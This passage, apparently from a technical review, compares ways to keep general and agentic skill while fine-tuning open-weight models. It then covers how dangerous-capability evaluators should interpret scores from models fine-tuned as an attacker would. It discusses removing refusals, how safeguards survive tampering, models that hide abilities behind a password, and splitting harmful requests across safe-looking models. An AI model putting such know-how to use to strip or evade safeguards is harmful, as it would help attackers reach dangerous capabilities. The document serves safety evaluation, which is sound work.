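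No mixture preserved the full IFEval score. With low-rank adapters, the model learned less and still forgot. Chat answers written by Qwen3-8B itself protected its chat skills better than answers from the larger Qwen3-32B. This fits the finding in *RL's Razor* that training on a model's own text causes less forgetting.

### How small a share is enough?

A much smaller share of general data can work when the skill is predicting ordinary text. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) trained small models on web text, then fine-tuned them on 12 kinds of text, including biomedical papers and computer code. They mixed the original web text into the fine-tuning data at shares from 0% to 5% and measured forgetting as the rise in loss on web text. A 1% share prevented most of the rise, with little effect on loss on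 the fine-tuning domains.

Across about 1,500 runs, they found that this formula predicted the general loss well:

L_after = L_before + A × D^b / ((1 + B × α) × N)^c + E,

where D is the amount of domain text, N is the number of parameters in the model, and A, B, E, b and c are constants fitted separately for each domain. More domain text means more forgetting, and a larger model forgets less. Adding general text has the same effect in the formula as making the model larger. For PubMed Central, a collection of biomedical papers, B is 474 and c is 0.69. A 1% share therefore acts like a model 5.7 times as large and cuts the middle term by about 70%. A 5% share cuts it by about 89%.

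Mixing in general web text sometimes also improved results in the target domain. When Bethune and colleagues had only 900,000 tokens of company emails to train on, adding a little web text kept the model from memorizing the emails. Too much web text left less training on the emails and made the result worse.

The trainer doesn't need a large stock of general text, but it should be varied. In one run where general text made up 1% of the training mix, the model had seen about 600,000 tokens of it by the time the domain result was at its best. When the researchers limited the amount of general text and trained for longer, the model saw the same passages many times and began to overfit them, and its loss on general text rose again.

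The study does not show that 1% is enough for an agent, because it measured only loss and its largest model had 1.27 billion parameters. A model can stop making valid tool calls while its average loss on web text barely changes, because such calls are very rare in web text. Pretraining text also gives a model little practice in following instructions, which probably explains much of the difference between the 1% that was enough in this study and the 30% that was not quite enough for Qwen3-8B.

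### When the original data is secret

Developers of open-weight models rarely publish their instruction data. A trainer can substitute a public dataset, but its tasks may differ from those that gave the model its skills. In *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ding and Wang (2025) had the model write the general prompts itself. They gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct only the marker that opens a user's turn, and the model continued with a plausible user request. Repeating this produced 100,000 requests, many about code, mathematics and reasoning.

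Three models, including Llama, then each wrote three answers to every request. The same models graded all nine answers, and the researchers kept the one with the highest average grade. They trained Llama on a mixture of 17% medical questions and 83% general examples, and repeated the training with eight public datasets in place of the reconstructed one. The general average covers four tests, including IFEval and the hardest problems in MATH.

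| General data in the mixture | General average | MATH, hardest level |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model, no medical training) | 39.00 | 23.34 |
| Best public dataset | 38.81 | 22.30 |
| Worst public dataset | 35.91 | 15.41 |
| Llama's requests and single answers, unfiltered | 38.81 | 23.11 |
| Llama's requests, best of nine answers from three models | 39.21 | 23.29 |

Llama's own unfiltered answers did as well as the best public dataset, so the stronger outside models added little. A poor choice of public dataset lowered the mathematics score by almost eight points. Testing with IFEval alone would have missed this drop, because the IFEval score changed by less than two points with every dataset and usually rose.

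Ding and Wang did not report training on the medical questions alone, so it is unclear how much the model would have forgotten without the general data. Their very small learning rate and single pass through the data may have been enough to limit the damage. With 83% general data, learning the same amount of medicine takes almost six times as much training as it would without mixing, but they give no medical score, so readers can't tell how much medicine the model learned.

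### How training on a model's own answers can still do harm

Fine-tuning a model even on its own answers can lower its score on IFEval, a test of instruction following. Thinking Machines had Qwen3-32B answer general prompts, then fine-tuned it on the stored answers with no domain data. Its IFEval score fell at every practical learning rate the team tried.

If the model wrote the answers by sampling from its own probabilities, the average gradient at the start of training is exactly zero, so on average the model has nothing to learn from them. But each training step uses a small batch, which is an imperfect sample. For example, if the model opens half its replies with a greeting and a batch of four happens to contain three greetings, the step makes greetings more likely. The next batch shifts some other habit. These random changes are more likely to hurt a well-trained model than to help it.

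After the first few steps, the stored answers are also off-policy data, because an earlier version of the model wrote them. Thinking Machines offers this only as a possible explanation, but its other results are consistent with it. In the document experiments, the IFEval score stopped falling and began to recover as the learning rate shrank towards zero, as one would expect if large, noisy steps were part of the problem. Bethune and colleagues found something similar in pretraining. Their constant E stays above zero even when all the training text is general, because training again at a higher learning rate undoes some of the benefit of ending pretraining at a low one.

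### On-policy distillation with the original model as teacher

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In on-policy distillation the student writes the text and the teacher only grades it. To repair a specialized model, the trainer uses the original model as the teacher and proceeds as follows:

1. Give the specialized model a general prompt and let it write a reply.
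2. Run the original model over that reply to find the probability it would have given each token.
3. Give each token the reward ln(p_original / p_specialized).
4. Adjust the specialized model so that tokens with positive rewards become more likely and tokens with negative rewards less likely.
5. Repeat with new replies from the adjusted model, leaving the original model unchanged.

Suppose the specialized model starts to continue the user's text instead of answering it. If it gave the first token of that continuation a probability of 0.6 and the original model would have given it 0.03, the reward for that token is ln(0.03/0.6) ≈ −3.0. If the first token of a proper answer has a probability of 0.1 under the specialized model and 0.8 under the original, its reward is ln(0.8/0.1) ≈ 2.1. Averaged over the specialized model's replies, the reward is the negative of the reverse KL divergence from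 the original model, so training moves the specialized model closer to the original on these prompts.

This procedure avoids the problem with stored answers. If the two models behave identically, the reward is zero for every token, not just on average, so an unlucky batch doesn't change the specialized model. If that model drifts anyway, the drift appears in its next replies, and the original model's probabilities correct it. Learning is also faster than in ordinary reinforcement learning, because each token gets its own reward instead of the whole attempt getting one.

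In the company-assistant experiment, distillation on Tulu 3 prompts raised the IFEval score from 79% to 83%. It also raised the knowledge score from 36% to 41%, although the prompts were unrelated to the company's documents. The original model lacked knowledge of those documents, so distilling from it could not have added any. If the rise is more than noise, the specialized model must have already learned some facts that it could not express well until its instruction following improved. The 36% score would then overstate how much knowledge was lost by mixing in chat data.

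The method can only reward what the specialized model writes. Goedel-Prover-V2 almost never called tools after its specialization. A model like that would give the original model few tool calls to reward, so it might need some example traces first. If the prompts include domain questions, the original model would penalize correct answers that depend on knowledge it lacks, and distillation could remove the new knowledge.

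*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results with this repair. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on chemistry questions, tool calls or medical reasoning and then distilled from the original model on general prompts, which restored only part of the lost skill. They were comparing the repair with their own method, and Thinking Machines sells the kind of training it recommends, so neither group is neutral.

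Developers of large models have adopted on-policy distillation anyway, because a skill learned in one stage of reinforcement learning often weakens in the next. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports that some stages shortened the model's reasoning and made it worse at mathematics, while training on human preferences could weaken instruction following. Its developers used the best earlier version for each type of test as a teacher. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a similar final stage, with prompts drawn from the tasks on which each teacher had trained. An evaluator could likewise give a specialized model tool-use tasks as well as chat prompts. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a teacher taken from an earlier training stage as a memory of that stage, and stresses testing each capability separately.

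According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), many leading developers now also train a separate specialist for each field and combine them in one student by on-policy distillation. The specialists are usually the same size as the student. This adoption is decent evidence that developers find the method worthwhile, but it doesn't measure how much agentic skill the method preserves after training on biology or cyber text.

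### Using a worked example as the teacher

Shenfeld and Damani's team tried to prevent the loss of general skill rather than repair it afterwards. In their method, self-distillation fine-tuning, one copy of the model acts as the teacher and gets a question and an expert's worked answer. Another copy, the student, gets only the question and writes its own reply, and training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's. The student learns the content of the expert's answer in something close to its own wording.

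The teacher must be both correct and similar to the original model. On a test of choosing the right tool call, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct succeeded 42% of the time unaided and 100% of the time with a worked answer in the prompt. With the worked answer, its behaviour was 0.68 nats from the original model's, compared with 1.26 for a model trained on the same answers by SFT.

Self-distillation was the only method the team tested that improved each new skill without a significant loss on six general tests, including IFEval. It also taught new facts well. After training on material about natural disasters in 2025, the model answered 89% of direct questions fully correctly, compared with 80% after SFT on questions and answers and 9% after continued pretraining on the articles. The 9% result suggests that training on raw papers may be a poor way to specialize a model.

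Self-distillation also helped when the training data contained only short answers without reasoning. Olmo-3-7B-Think, a reasoning model, initially scored 31.2% on a medical test and averaged 4,612 tokens per reply. SFT on this data lowered the score to 23.5% and the average length to 3,273 tokens. Self-distillation raised the score to 43.7% and shortened replies less, to 4,180 tokens.

Shenfeld and colleagues report that self-distillation took about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and four times as long. It did worse than SFT on a 3-billion-parameter model, which was too weak at learning from an example in its prompt. On chemistry questions, it beat SFT by four points at 7 billion parameters and by seven at 14 billion. The student sometimes picked up odd habits, such as starting an answer with "Based on the text" when there was no text. The tool-use test only covered choosing a correct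 call, so it is not evidence about long tasks.

### Merging weights

Merging needs no training. The trainer averages the two sets of weights,

θ_merged = (1 − λ) × θ_specialized + λ × θ_original,

and tests a few values of λ. A simple model shows why a small λ can be a good bargain. Suppose the general loss is shaped like a bowl with its lowest point at the original weights, and the domain loss like a bowl with its lowest point at the specialized weights. Merging then leaves (1 − λ)² of the general damage and gives up λ² of the domain gain. With λ at 0.25, the merged model recovers 44% of the lost general skill and gives up only 6% of the domain gain.

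Primus followed roughly this pattern, although its recovery also included some retraining. Goedel-Prover-V2 did not, because every blend that called tools was worse at proofs. The bowl shapes are a reasonable approximation only when the two sets of weights are close together, and very heavy specialization may move them too far apart. Merging takes little effort to try, so a trainer can test whether it works for their model.

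### Routing between two models

Routing leaves the original and specialized models unchanged and chooses between them during generation. Ki and colleagues proposed critical-point routing (CPR), which chooses for every token. A small network uses the original model's internal state to estimate whether the specialized model is needed. It learns from tokens in the domain training data where the original model's top prediction is wrong and the specialized model's is right. To avoid switching back and forth, CPR averages each estimate with earlier ones, and it blends the two models' predictions when the average doesn't clearly favor either model.

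The figures are average percentage scores on three domain tests and three general tests.

| Model and field | Original: domain / general | Specialized | CPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B, mathematics | 40.8 / 59.2 | 53.3 / 52.5 | 56.1 / 61.4 |
| Llama3.1-8B, mathematics | 38.3 / 63.4 | 54.9 / 48.9 | 60.4 / 62.8 |
| Gemma3-4B, medicine | 40.1 / 59.2 | 52.0 / 55.8 | 53.4 / 61.9 |
| Llama3.1-8B, medicine | 54.3 / 63.4 | 59.2 / 56.9 | 61.7 / 64.4 |

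CPR lost at most half a point of general skill and, on average, beat the specialized model in its own field. It used the specialized model for only about a third of tokens. But the two models must be in memory at the same time, and replies took 1.40 to 1.44 times as long as with the specialized model alone.

CPR caused some domain losses that the averages don't show. On PubMedQA, the test closest to the medical training data, Gemma with CPR scored 66.8%, compared with 75.7% for the specialized model. When Ki and colleagues used a much stronger mathematics specialist made by another team, CPR raised the general score from 45.2% to 64.1% but lowered the mathematics score from 85.4% to 73.0%. An evaluator who wants the most domain skill from a strong specialist would not accept that trade-off for every question.

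Averaging the two models' predictions at every token requires no router and did almost as well as CPR for Gemma in medicine. But it was slower, and for Llama in mathematics it lost seven points of general skill.

None of these tests involved an agent. In a long task, CPR could in principle use the original model to format a tool call and the specialized one to supply a technical detail, but the router would have to choose well between them over thousands of tokens. It is simpler to divide the work by stage, as Chung and colleagues did when they made their training traces. With Qwen3-32B searching and Goedel-Prover-V2 writing the proofs, about 21% of the proofs passed the checker, against 0.46% when Qwen3-32B did both. This is a small agentic task with an obvious handover point, but it shows that two models together can complete work that the original model nearly always fails.

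### Chat data or tool-use traces?

A trainer who wants to preserve agentic skill can use chat data or traces of agents at work as the general examples. Chat data protects instruction following, which agents depend on, but Thinking Machines did not test whether it also protects the ability to call tools or recover from errors. Agent traces exercise those skills directly.

*AgentTuning* (2023) was an early attempt to make open models better at unfamiliar agent tasks while at least maintaining their scores on MMLU, grade-school mathematics and programming. It recorded agents completing tasks and used the recordings, a dataset called AgentInstruct, in instruction training. Agentic skill was the speciality being added then, but today's open models already have considerable agentic skill, so training on poor recordings can make them worse.

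Shi, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis*, compared four trace datasets, including their own, GAIS. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base separately on 7,000 examples from each and tested the resulting models on BFCL's basic multi-turn tasks. The percentages are for models that answered without reasoning first.

| Traces | Average tool calls per trace | Multi-turn success |
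|---|---|---|
| ToolLLM | 2.36 | 0.5% |
| ToolACE | 1.74 | 5.0% |
| Nemotron | 2.75 | 35.0% |
| GAIS | 5.47 | 37.0% |

Qwen3-8B, the developer's own instruction-trained version, also scored 37.0%. The weaker datasets contain mostly simple look-ups. In the older datasets whose call chains Shi and colleagues analysed, over 90% of the examples have few or no calls that depend on earlier ones. Training on the older datasets typically lowered the agentic scores of models that already followed instructions, while training on GAIS raised them. Adding tool-use traces to protect agentic skill could therefore reduce it instead.

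Good traces do not replace general data. All four datasets lowered the base model's scores on MMLU and common-sense questions, although most raised its scores on reasoning tests. GAIS caused the smallest losses.

Traces should also include cases where the right action is to do nothing. The traces used to repair Goedel-Prover-V2 had no such cases, and after training on 120,000 traces the model correctly held back only 67% of the time, compared with 80% for the original model. Chung and colleagues suggest adding examples with no suitable tool. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, training on a mixture of permitted requests and requests that the agent had to refuse or handle differently worked better than training on either kind alone.

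The evidence suggests mixing in both chat data and varied, multi-step traces, preferably written by the original model. An evaluator could have that model do harmless tasks in the same agent software as the final test, keep the successful attempts, and add them to the biology or cyber data. None of the studies above tried this, so the best proportions of each kind of data are unknown.

### The methods compared

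The evidence is weakest in the last column, because most of these methods have results for instruction following or question answering but not for long tasks.

| Method | What it needs | What it preserved | Cost in domain score | Agentic test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing in 1% pretraining text | Original or similar text | Most of the ability to predict general text | Little or none, measured by loss | None |
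| Mixing in 30% chat data | General prompts, answers from the original model | 34 of 40 IFEval points | 7 of 25 points gained | None |
| Self-written requests and answers | Time to generate and filter them | Nearly all of the general average | Not reported | None |
| On-policy distillation from the original | Both models, suitable prompts | IFEval back to within 2 points; only partial recovery in a later study | None seen; knowledge rose | None for this repair |
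| Self-distillation | Worked answers, a capable model, 2.5 times the computation | Most general skill | None at 7 billion parameters; worse than SFT at 3 billion | Single tool calls |
| Weight merging | Both sets of weights | Part of Primus's lost skill | Small for Primus, large for Goedel-Prover-V2 | Proofs with a search tool; no good blend |
| Token-level routing | Both models in memory, a trained router | General scores to within half a point | None on average; 12 points with a strong specialist | None |
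| Retraining on tool-use traces | At least 100 good traces | Most single tool calls, under half of multi-turn skill | Small loss on one proof test, gain on another | BFCL and proofs with a search tool |

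## What a specialized model's scores show about worst-case risk

Evaluators who fine-tune a model as an attacker would are usually trying to reach a conclusion about real attackers. They hope to argue as follows:

1. We trained this model about as well as a determined attacker could.
2. It still scored below the danger threshold.
3. Attackers have no better way to use the model.
4. Attackers will therefore stay below the threshold too.

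A success needs no such argument. If the specialized model completes a dangerous task, at least one method works, and it makes no difference whether a better one exists. A failure shows only that one method did not work. If M is the set of methods that attackers could realistically try and S is the smaller set that the evaluator tried, then

best score in S ≤ best score in M,

and the evaluator sees only the left-hand side.

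### Testing the premises

A large training budget is weak evidence that an evaluator trained the model well, because longer training can also cause more forgetting and may leave the model weaker. Casper and colleagues point out that even an ordinary fine-tuning attack can vary in its data, learning rate, length and algorithm, and that nobody yet knows which combinations an evaluator has to test. Some attacks may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so an attacker can afford to try many.

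OpenAI's case for gpt-oss is stronger than most on this point because Wallace and colleagues tried several methods. In biology, they also had copies of the model answer each question independently and took the most common answer, but this did not help. They acknowledge that their agent software was simple and their cyber training data covered cryptography well but included no real, previously unknown software vulnerabilities.

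Even an accurate low score may not show that worst-case risk is low. Wallace and colleagues write that good results on their cyber tests would not prove High capability, but that poor results would be strong evidence that a model lacks skills it would need for autonomous attacks. That inference is reasonable for the version they tested, but it holds for an attacker's version only if fine-tuning did not remove those skills and no easy fix would supply them. An attacker may not need full autonomy either, since a person can take over where the model gets stuck. Outsiders also can't check a score against a private threshold, which was METR's remaining objection to OpenAI's study. Ideally, METR would like developers to publish their thresholds and not change them for each new model.

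The hardest premise to defend is that attackers have no better method. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, research indicates that elicitation can improve a model as much as training it with five to twenty times more computation. *The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 study, notes that people have sometimes drawn out a model's hidden abilities long after its release. It also tested models that revealed certain abilities only when given a password, and found that fine-tuning was the best way to reveal those abilities without the password. This result is a good reason to include fine-tuning in an evaluation, but it does not show that training on a new field leaves a model's other skills intact.

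In its elicitation guidelines, METR (2024) accepts that evaluators cannot rule out a dramatic improvement in a model's performance, because another team might try 100 strategies and find one that works within a week. METR therefore asks evaluators to declare only that they know of no easy way to improve performance dramatically. An evaluator whose specialized model has lost general skill can't honestly declare this, because repairing the model or going back to the original may be an easy improvement.

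### Four patterns of scores

An evaluator can compare the specialized model's scores on knowledge tests and end-to-end tasks with those of the original model with its refusals removed. Each pattern of scores has several possible explanations, so the comparison is mostly useful for choosing what to test next.

If both scores rise, the model may have learned something useful and kept its general skills. The scores may also have risen because the model saw the test tasks during training, became familiar with one piece of agent software, or found a loophole in the scoring. METR advises looking for specific evidence of memorization, such as long verbatim quotations from a known solution or a high score despite poor reasoning. General skill may even have fallen, if the new knowledge more than made up for the loss. The evaluator should run new tasks in different agent software, then briefly retrain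 the model on general tasks and test it again. If the score rises further, the first result understated what an attacker could do.

Results are most ambiguous when fine-tuning raises a model's knowledge scores but leaves its end-to-end success rate unchanged. The tasks may not need the new knowledge, or the model may have improved only at taking knowledge tests. The tasks may be so hard that both the original and fine-tuned models fail nearly all of them, as happened on OpenAI's cyber ranges. A real gain in knowledge may also have offset a loss of skill.

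To distinguish between these, an evaluator can run both models with and without the relevant facts in the prompt. If the facts do not help the original model, a lack of knowledge probably wasn't holding it back. If they do help, but the specialized model does worse than the original when both have them, the specialized model has probably lost skill. In the earlier hypothetical 10-step task, the original model succeeded 44% of the time and the specialized one 43%. Supplying the facts would raise these rates to 74% and 54%, and the wider gap would reveal the specialized model's loss of skill.

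Higher knowledge scores with lower end-to-end success can result from forgetting or from a faulty set-up. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, warns that evaluators who host a model themselves may accidentally run it in a degraded state. For example, they might use the wrong chat template (the fixed markup around each message) or store the weights at too low a precision.

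An evaluator who sees this pattern should therefore run the original model through the same set-up and compare the results with its published scores. The evaluator should then check for suppressed skill by correcting malformed tool calls, counting reasoning tokens and retraining briefly on general tasks. If a repair lifts the specialized model above the original, the evaluator should use the repaired score. If no repair helps, this kind of training probably does not help an attacker, and the original model is the greater concern.

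When both scores fall, the training probably went wrong. The learning rate may have been too high, the data may have been poor, or the model may no longer answer in a format the grader accepts. The evaluator can test checkpoints (copies of the model saved earlier in training) and see whether the final model can answer questions from its own training data. Such a result is usually very weak evidence of what a competent attacker could achieve. It matters more if the developer designed the model to break down under fine-tuning, because the evaluator then needs to find out whether other training settings avoid the breakdown.

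### Using the best result

An attacker will use whichever version works best, so the worst-case estimate should be the highest end-to-end score of any version tested. Those versions should include the original model with its refusals removed, several checkpoints of the specialized model, and any repaired or merged model. If the original completes 25% of tasks and the specialized model 15%, the estimate is at least 25%. Reporting 15% would make the release look safer because the evaluator's training went badly, even though anyone could still download the original weights. METR similarly advises evaluators to use the highest-performing version or explain why they expect their chosen versions to do best.

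However, the highest of several scores tends to overstate a model's ability because it partly reflects luck. Suppose an evaluator tests five versions on 40 tasks each, and every version would complete 20% of tasks in the long run. If their results are independent, the highest score will average about 27%. Evaluators can avoid this bias by choosing a version on one set of tasks and reporting its score on another.

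The International Network suggests, as a starting point, using 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation, plus a handful for exploration. For a benchmark with 40 challenges, such as Cybench, that would leave only 8 to 12 for the final score. The Network also says the number of items usually matters more than the percentages, and an evaluator with so few tasks would do better to tune on a different benchmark.

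### When a general agent consults a specialist

A specialized model that plans badly can still help an attacker if a general agent runs the operation and queries it for facts. Wallace and colleagues cite *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, a 2024 paper by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, when they discuss breaking a harmful request into safe-looking parts. Wallace and colleagues also say gpt-oss might have performed better if combined with other language models or used with software that delegates work to subagents.

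In the simple model of a 20-step task, combining the original's reliability with the specialist's knowledge gives a success rate of 0.8 × 0.97²⁰ ≈ 44%, compared with 33% for the original alone and 23% for the specialist alone. This assumes the two work together perfectly. In practice, the agent has to detect gaps in its own knowledge, send the specialist the right question and recognize a bad answer, and each of these may take some knowledge of the field. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search the web better in their own fields than other people do. They suggest the same may be true of language models, but know of no direct test in large models.

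A general agent may also get the same facts from a paper in its prompt, in which case a specialist adds only what documents do not easily provide. The possibility of combining the two is therefore a strong reason not to be reassured by a specialized model's low agentic score, but only weak evidence that specialization makes attackers much more capable. The theorem-proving experiment with Goedel-Prover-V2 shows that such a combination can work, though nobody seems to have published a comparable test in biology or cybersecurity.

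Evaluators could run that test fairly easily by giving the original model, with its refusals removed, a tool for querying the specialized model, then running the pair on the same end-to-end tasks. The result would go out of date when a better general agent became available, because an attacker could pair the specialized model with that agent instead.

### Attackers who make the same mistakes

Attackers may be less skilled than this reasoning assumes. An unskilled attacker might train only on domain text, set the learning rate too high and test only the model's knowledge. The resulting model would be as weak as a careless evaluator's, and its poor score would fairly predict that attacker's success.

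This argument deserves some weight in biology, where OpenAI's High threshold concerns meaningful help to novices. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of their biology data probably took more expertise than a novice has, so their result is closer to an upper estimate of what a novice could achieve by fine-tuning the model alone.

But a novice whose fine-tuning fails still has the original model. Novices also may not need to train anything, because they can download a model someone else has altered. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, and that researchers have found other variants built for malicious tasks. Suppose 100 people try to specialize a model and each has an independent 2% chance of doing it well. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%, and that person could then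 upload the weights for others to download.

Attackers' incompetence is therefore better protection against one attacker working alone than against everyone who might use a public model over several years. Evaluators can publish separate estimates for different kinds of attacker, and any estimate labelled "worst case" should assume a skilled one. The UK AI Security Institute already uses elicitation experiments to relate a model's abilities to attackers' technical skill, knowledge of the field and computing resources.

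### How many tasks a comparison needs

Suppose the original model completes 10 of 40 tasks and the specialized model completes 6, or 25% and 15%. If the results are unpaired, meaning that the analysis ignores which model solved which task, the 95% margin of error on the difference is

1.96 × √((0.25 × 0.75 + 0.15 × 0.85) / 40) ≈ 0.17.

The 10-point gap has a margin of error of about 17 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 27 points to a gain of 7. If the true loss were 10 points, an experiment of this size would detect it only about one time in five.

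Researchers often aim for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size. The number of tasks needed for each model is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.25 × 0.75 + 0.15 × 0.85) / 0.10² ≈ 250,

where 1.96 comes from the 95% confidence level and 0.84 from the 80% power. Few sets of end-to-end tasks are that large.

Running both models on the same tasks and comparing them task by task usually reduces the number of tasks needed to detect a difference, especially when the models tend to solve and fail the same ones. Suppose that, of 40 tasks, both models solve 4, only the original solves another 6, and only the specialized model solves another 2. Their results differ on 8 tasks, or 20%, so the variance of the difference per task is 0.20 − 0.10² = 0.19, compared with 0.315 for unpaired results.

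Repeated runs reduce the part of the variance that comes from run-to-run luck. Suppose that part is 0.15 of the 0.19, and the other 0.04 comes from real differences between tasks in how much fine-tuning helped or hurt. With m runs of every task, the variance becomes 0.04 + 0.15/m.

| Design | Variance per task | Margin with 40 tasks | Tasks needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run each | 0.315 | 17 points | 250 |
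| Paired, one run each | 0.19 | 14 points | 150 |
| Paired, five runs each | 0.07 | 8 points | 55 |

Running each task several times reduces the number of tasks needed but increases the total computation. Five runs of each of 55 tasks make 275 runs per model, compared with 150 for the paired design with single runs. New tasks, when available, are therefore a better use of a computing budget than repeated runs. An evaluator with only 40 tasks would need to run each one about 14 times.

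More runs cannot make up for an unrepresentative set of tasks. The confidence intervals in OpenAI's cyber results come from resampling repeated attempts at the same challenges, so they leave out uncertainty about how the model would do on different ones. The study also labels them 95% intervals, but they run from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which makes them 90% intervals. A true 95% interval that included uncertainty about the choice of challenges would be wider, making the small change in gpt-oss's score even less informative.

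### What a report should contain

Reports on specialized models should give general and agentic scores at several checkpoints, alongside the domain scores. With only a score from the end of training, readers cannot tell whether an earlier version was a better agent. A reasonable minimum would be IFEval, multi-turn BFCL and some harmless end-to-end tasks, such as fixing software bugs.

Some researchers already track general scores in this way to test tamper resistance, meaning how well an open-weight model's safeguards survive fine-tuning. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, fine-tuned eleven models for 500 steps and tested them every 100. At each checkpoint t, they calculated

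tamper resistance(t) = safety(t) × capability(t),

where safety is the share of WMDP-Bio questions the model gets wrong and capability is its average accuracy on MMLU and two other question sets. They then averaged this over the whole run. Scores did not always fall steadily and sometimes recovered for a while, which is a good argument for testing more than the endpoints. Each test had only 100 questions, though, so a score near 50% has a margin of about 10 points and some of the recoveries may be noise.

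Averaging suits *TamperTest*'s comparison of defences, but an attacker can stop training at the most useful checkpoint, so a worst-case estimate needs the highest score. *TamperTest* also includes no agentic tasks, and its safety measure can count broken output as ignorance. One version of Llama 3 8B, protected by a defence called TAR, had an average safety score of 0.917, meaning it answered only about 8% of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly, far fewer than guessing would get. The model probably often failed to give an answer that the scoring program could accept, and Dahlgren and Muhamed conclude that TAR achieved safety by sacrificing a working model.

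The report should also state how much domain and general text the evaluators used in training, who or what wrote it, and whether it included tool use. It should give the learning rate, the number of training steps, and what the evaluators tried and discarded. The UK AI Security Institute asks its own researchers to report negative results as well as positive ones. For a specialized model, a particularly useful negative result would be an abandoned run in which the model scored well on knowledge but stopped calling tools.

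Evaluators should report how many failures had each cause, because an attacker could fix some causes more easily than others. METR's guidelines class failures as "spurious" if a little training or better software would fix them on almost any task. These include refusals, formatting errors and giving up with plenty of budget left. "Real" failures, such as missing expertise or losing track of the goal, have no obvious fix. "Tradeoffs" have an easy fix for one kind of task, but that fix may cause problems on another. METR tells evaluators to fix spurious failures and rerun the task, or count those runs as successes.

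Most of the common failures Wallace and colleagues describe, such as parsing errors, poor use of time and giving up too soon, would be spurious failures or tradeoffs under this scheme. An evaluator following METR's guidelines would have tried to fix them before treating the low cyber scores as evidence of a limit. Counting failures by type would also let a report give a range for the score. If a model solves 6 of 40 tasks and 8 of its failures are spurious, its score is between 15% and 35%, depending on how many of those 8 runs would succeed after a fix.

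Current guidance covers only part of what such a report needs. The International Network recommends power analysis, repeated trials, full logs and a systematic record of failure types, but it does not cover agentic evaluations or the interpretation of results. A January 2026 draft from CAISI, introduced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, covers benchmark tests of both language models and agents, including how to analyse and report the results. According to METR, a report on third-party assessments from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, uses the term "methodology reviews" for checks like METR's review of OpenAI.

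METR's guidelines come closest to a test for lost general skill. Under them, a model being evaluated should reliably follow instructions, use its tools properly and make a reasonable attempt at the goal, and should not be noticeably worse at these things than earlier generations of models. A specialized model could lose a good deal of skill and still pass, because older models were worse agents. Comparing it with the same model before fine-tuning would reveal the loss. METR describes its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses", and had not yet carried out a full evaluation by this method when it published them.

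Evaluators should set the threshold, the main comparison and the rule for choosing the best version before they see the final scores. The International Network considers such preregistration good practice, and *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a protocol for it. As a further check, METR suggests having another team try to improve the model's performance significantly after the report is finished. With a specialized model, that team could start by running the original model on the same tasks.
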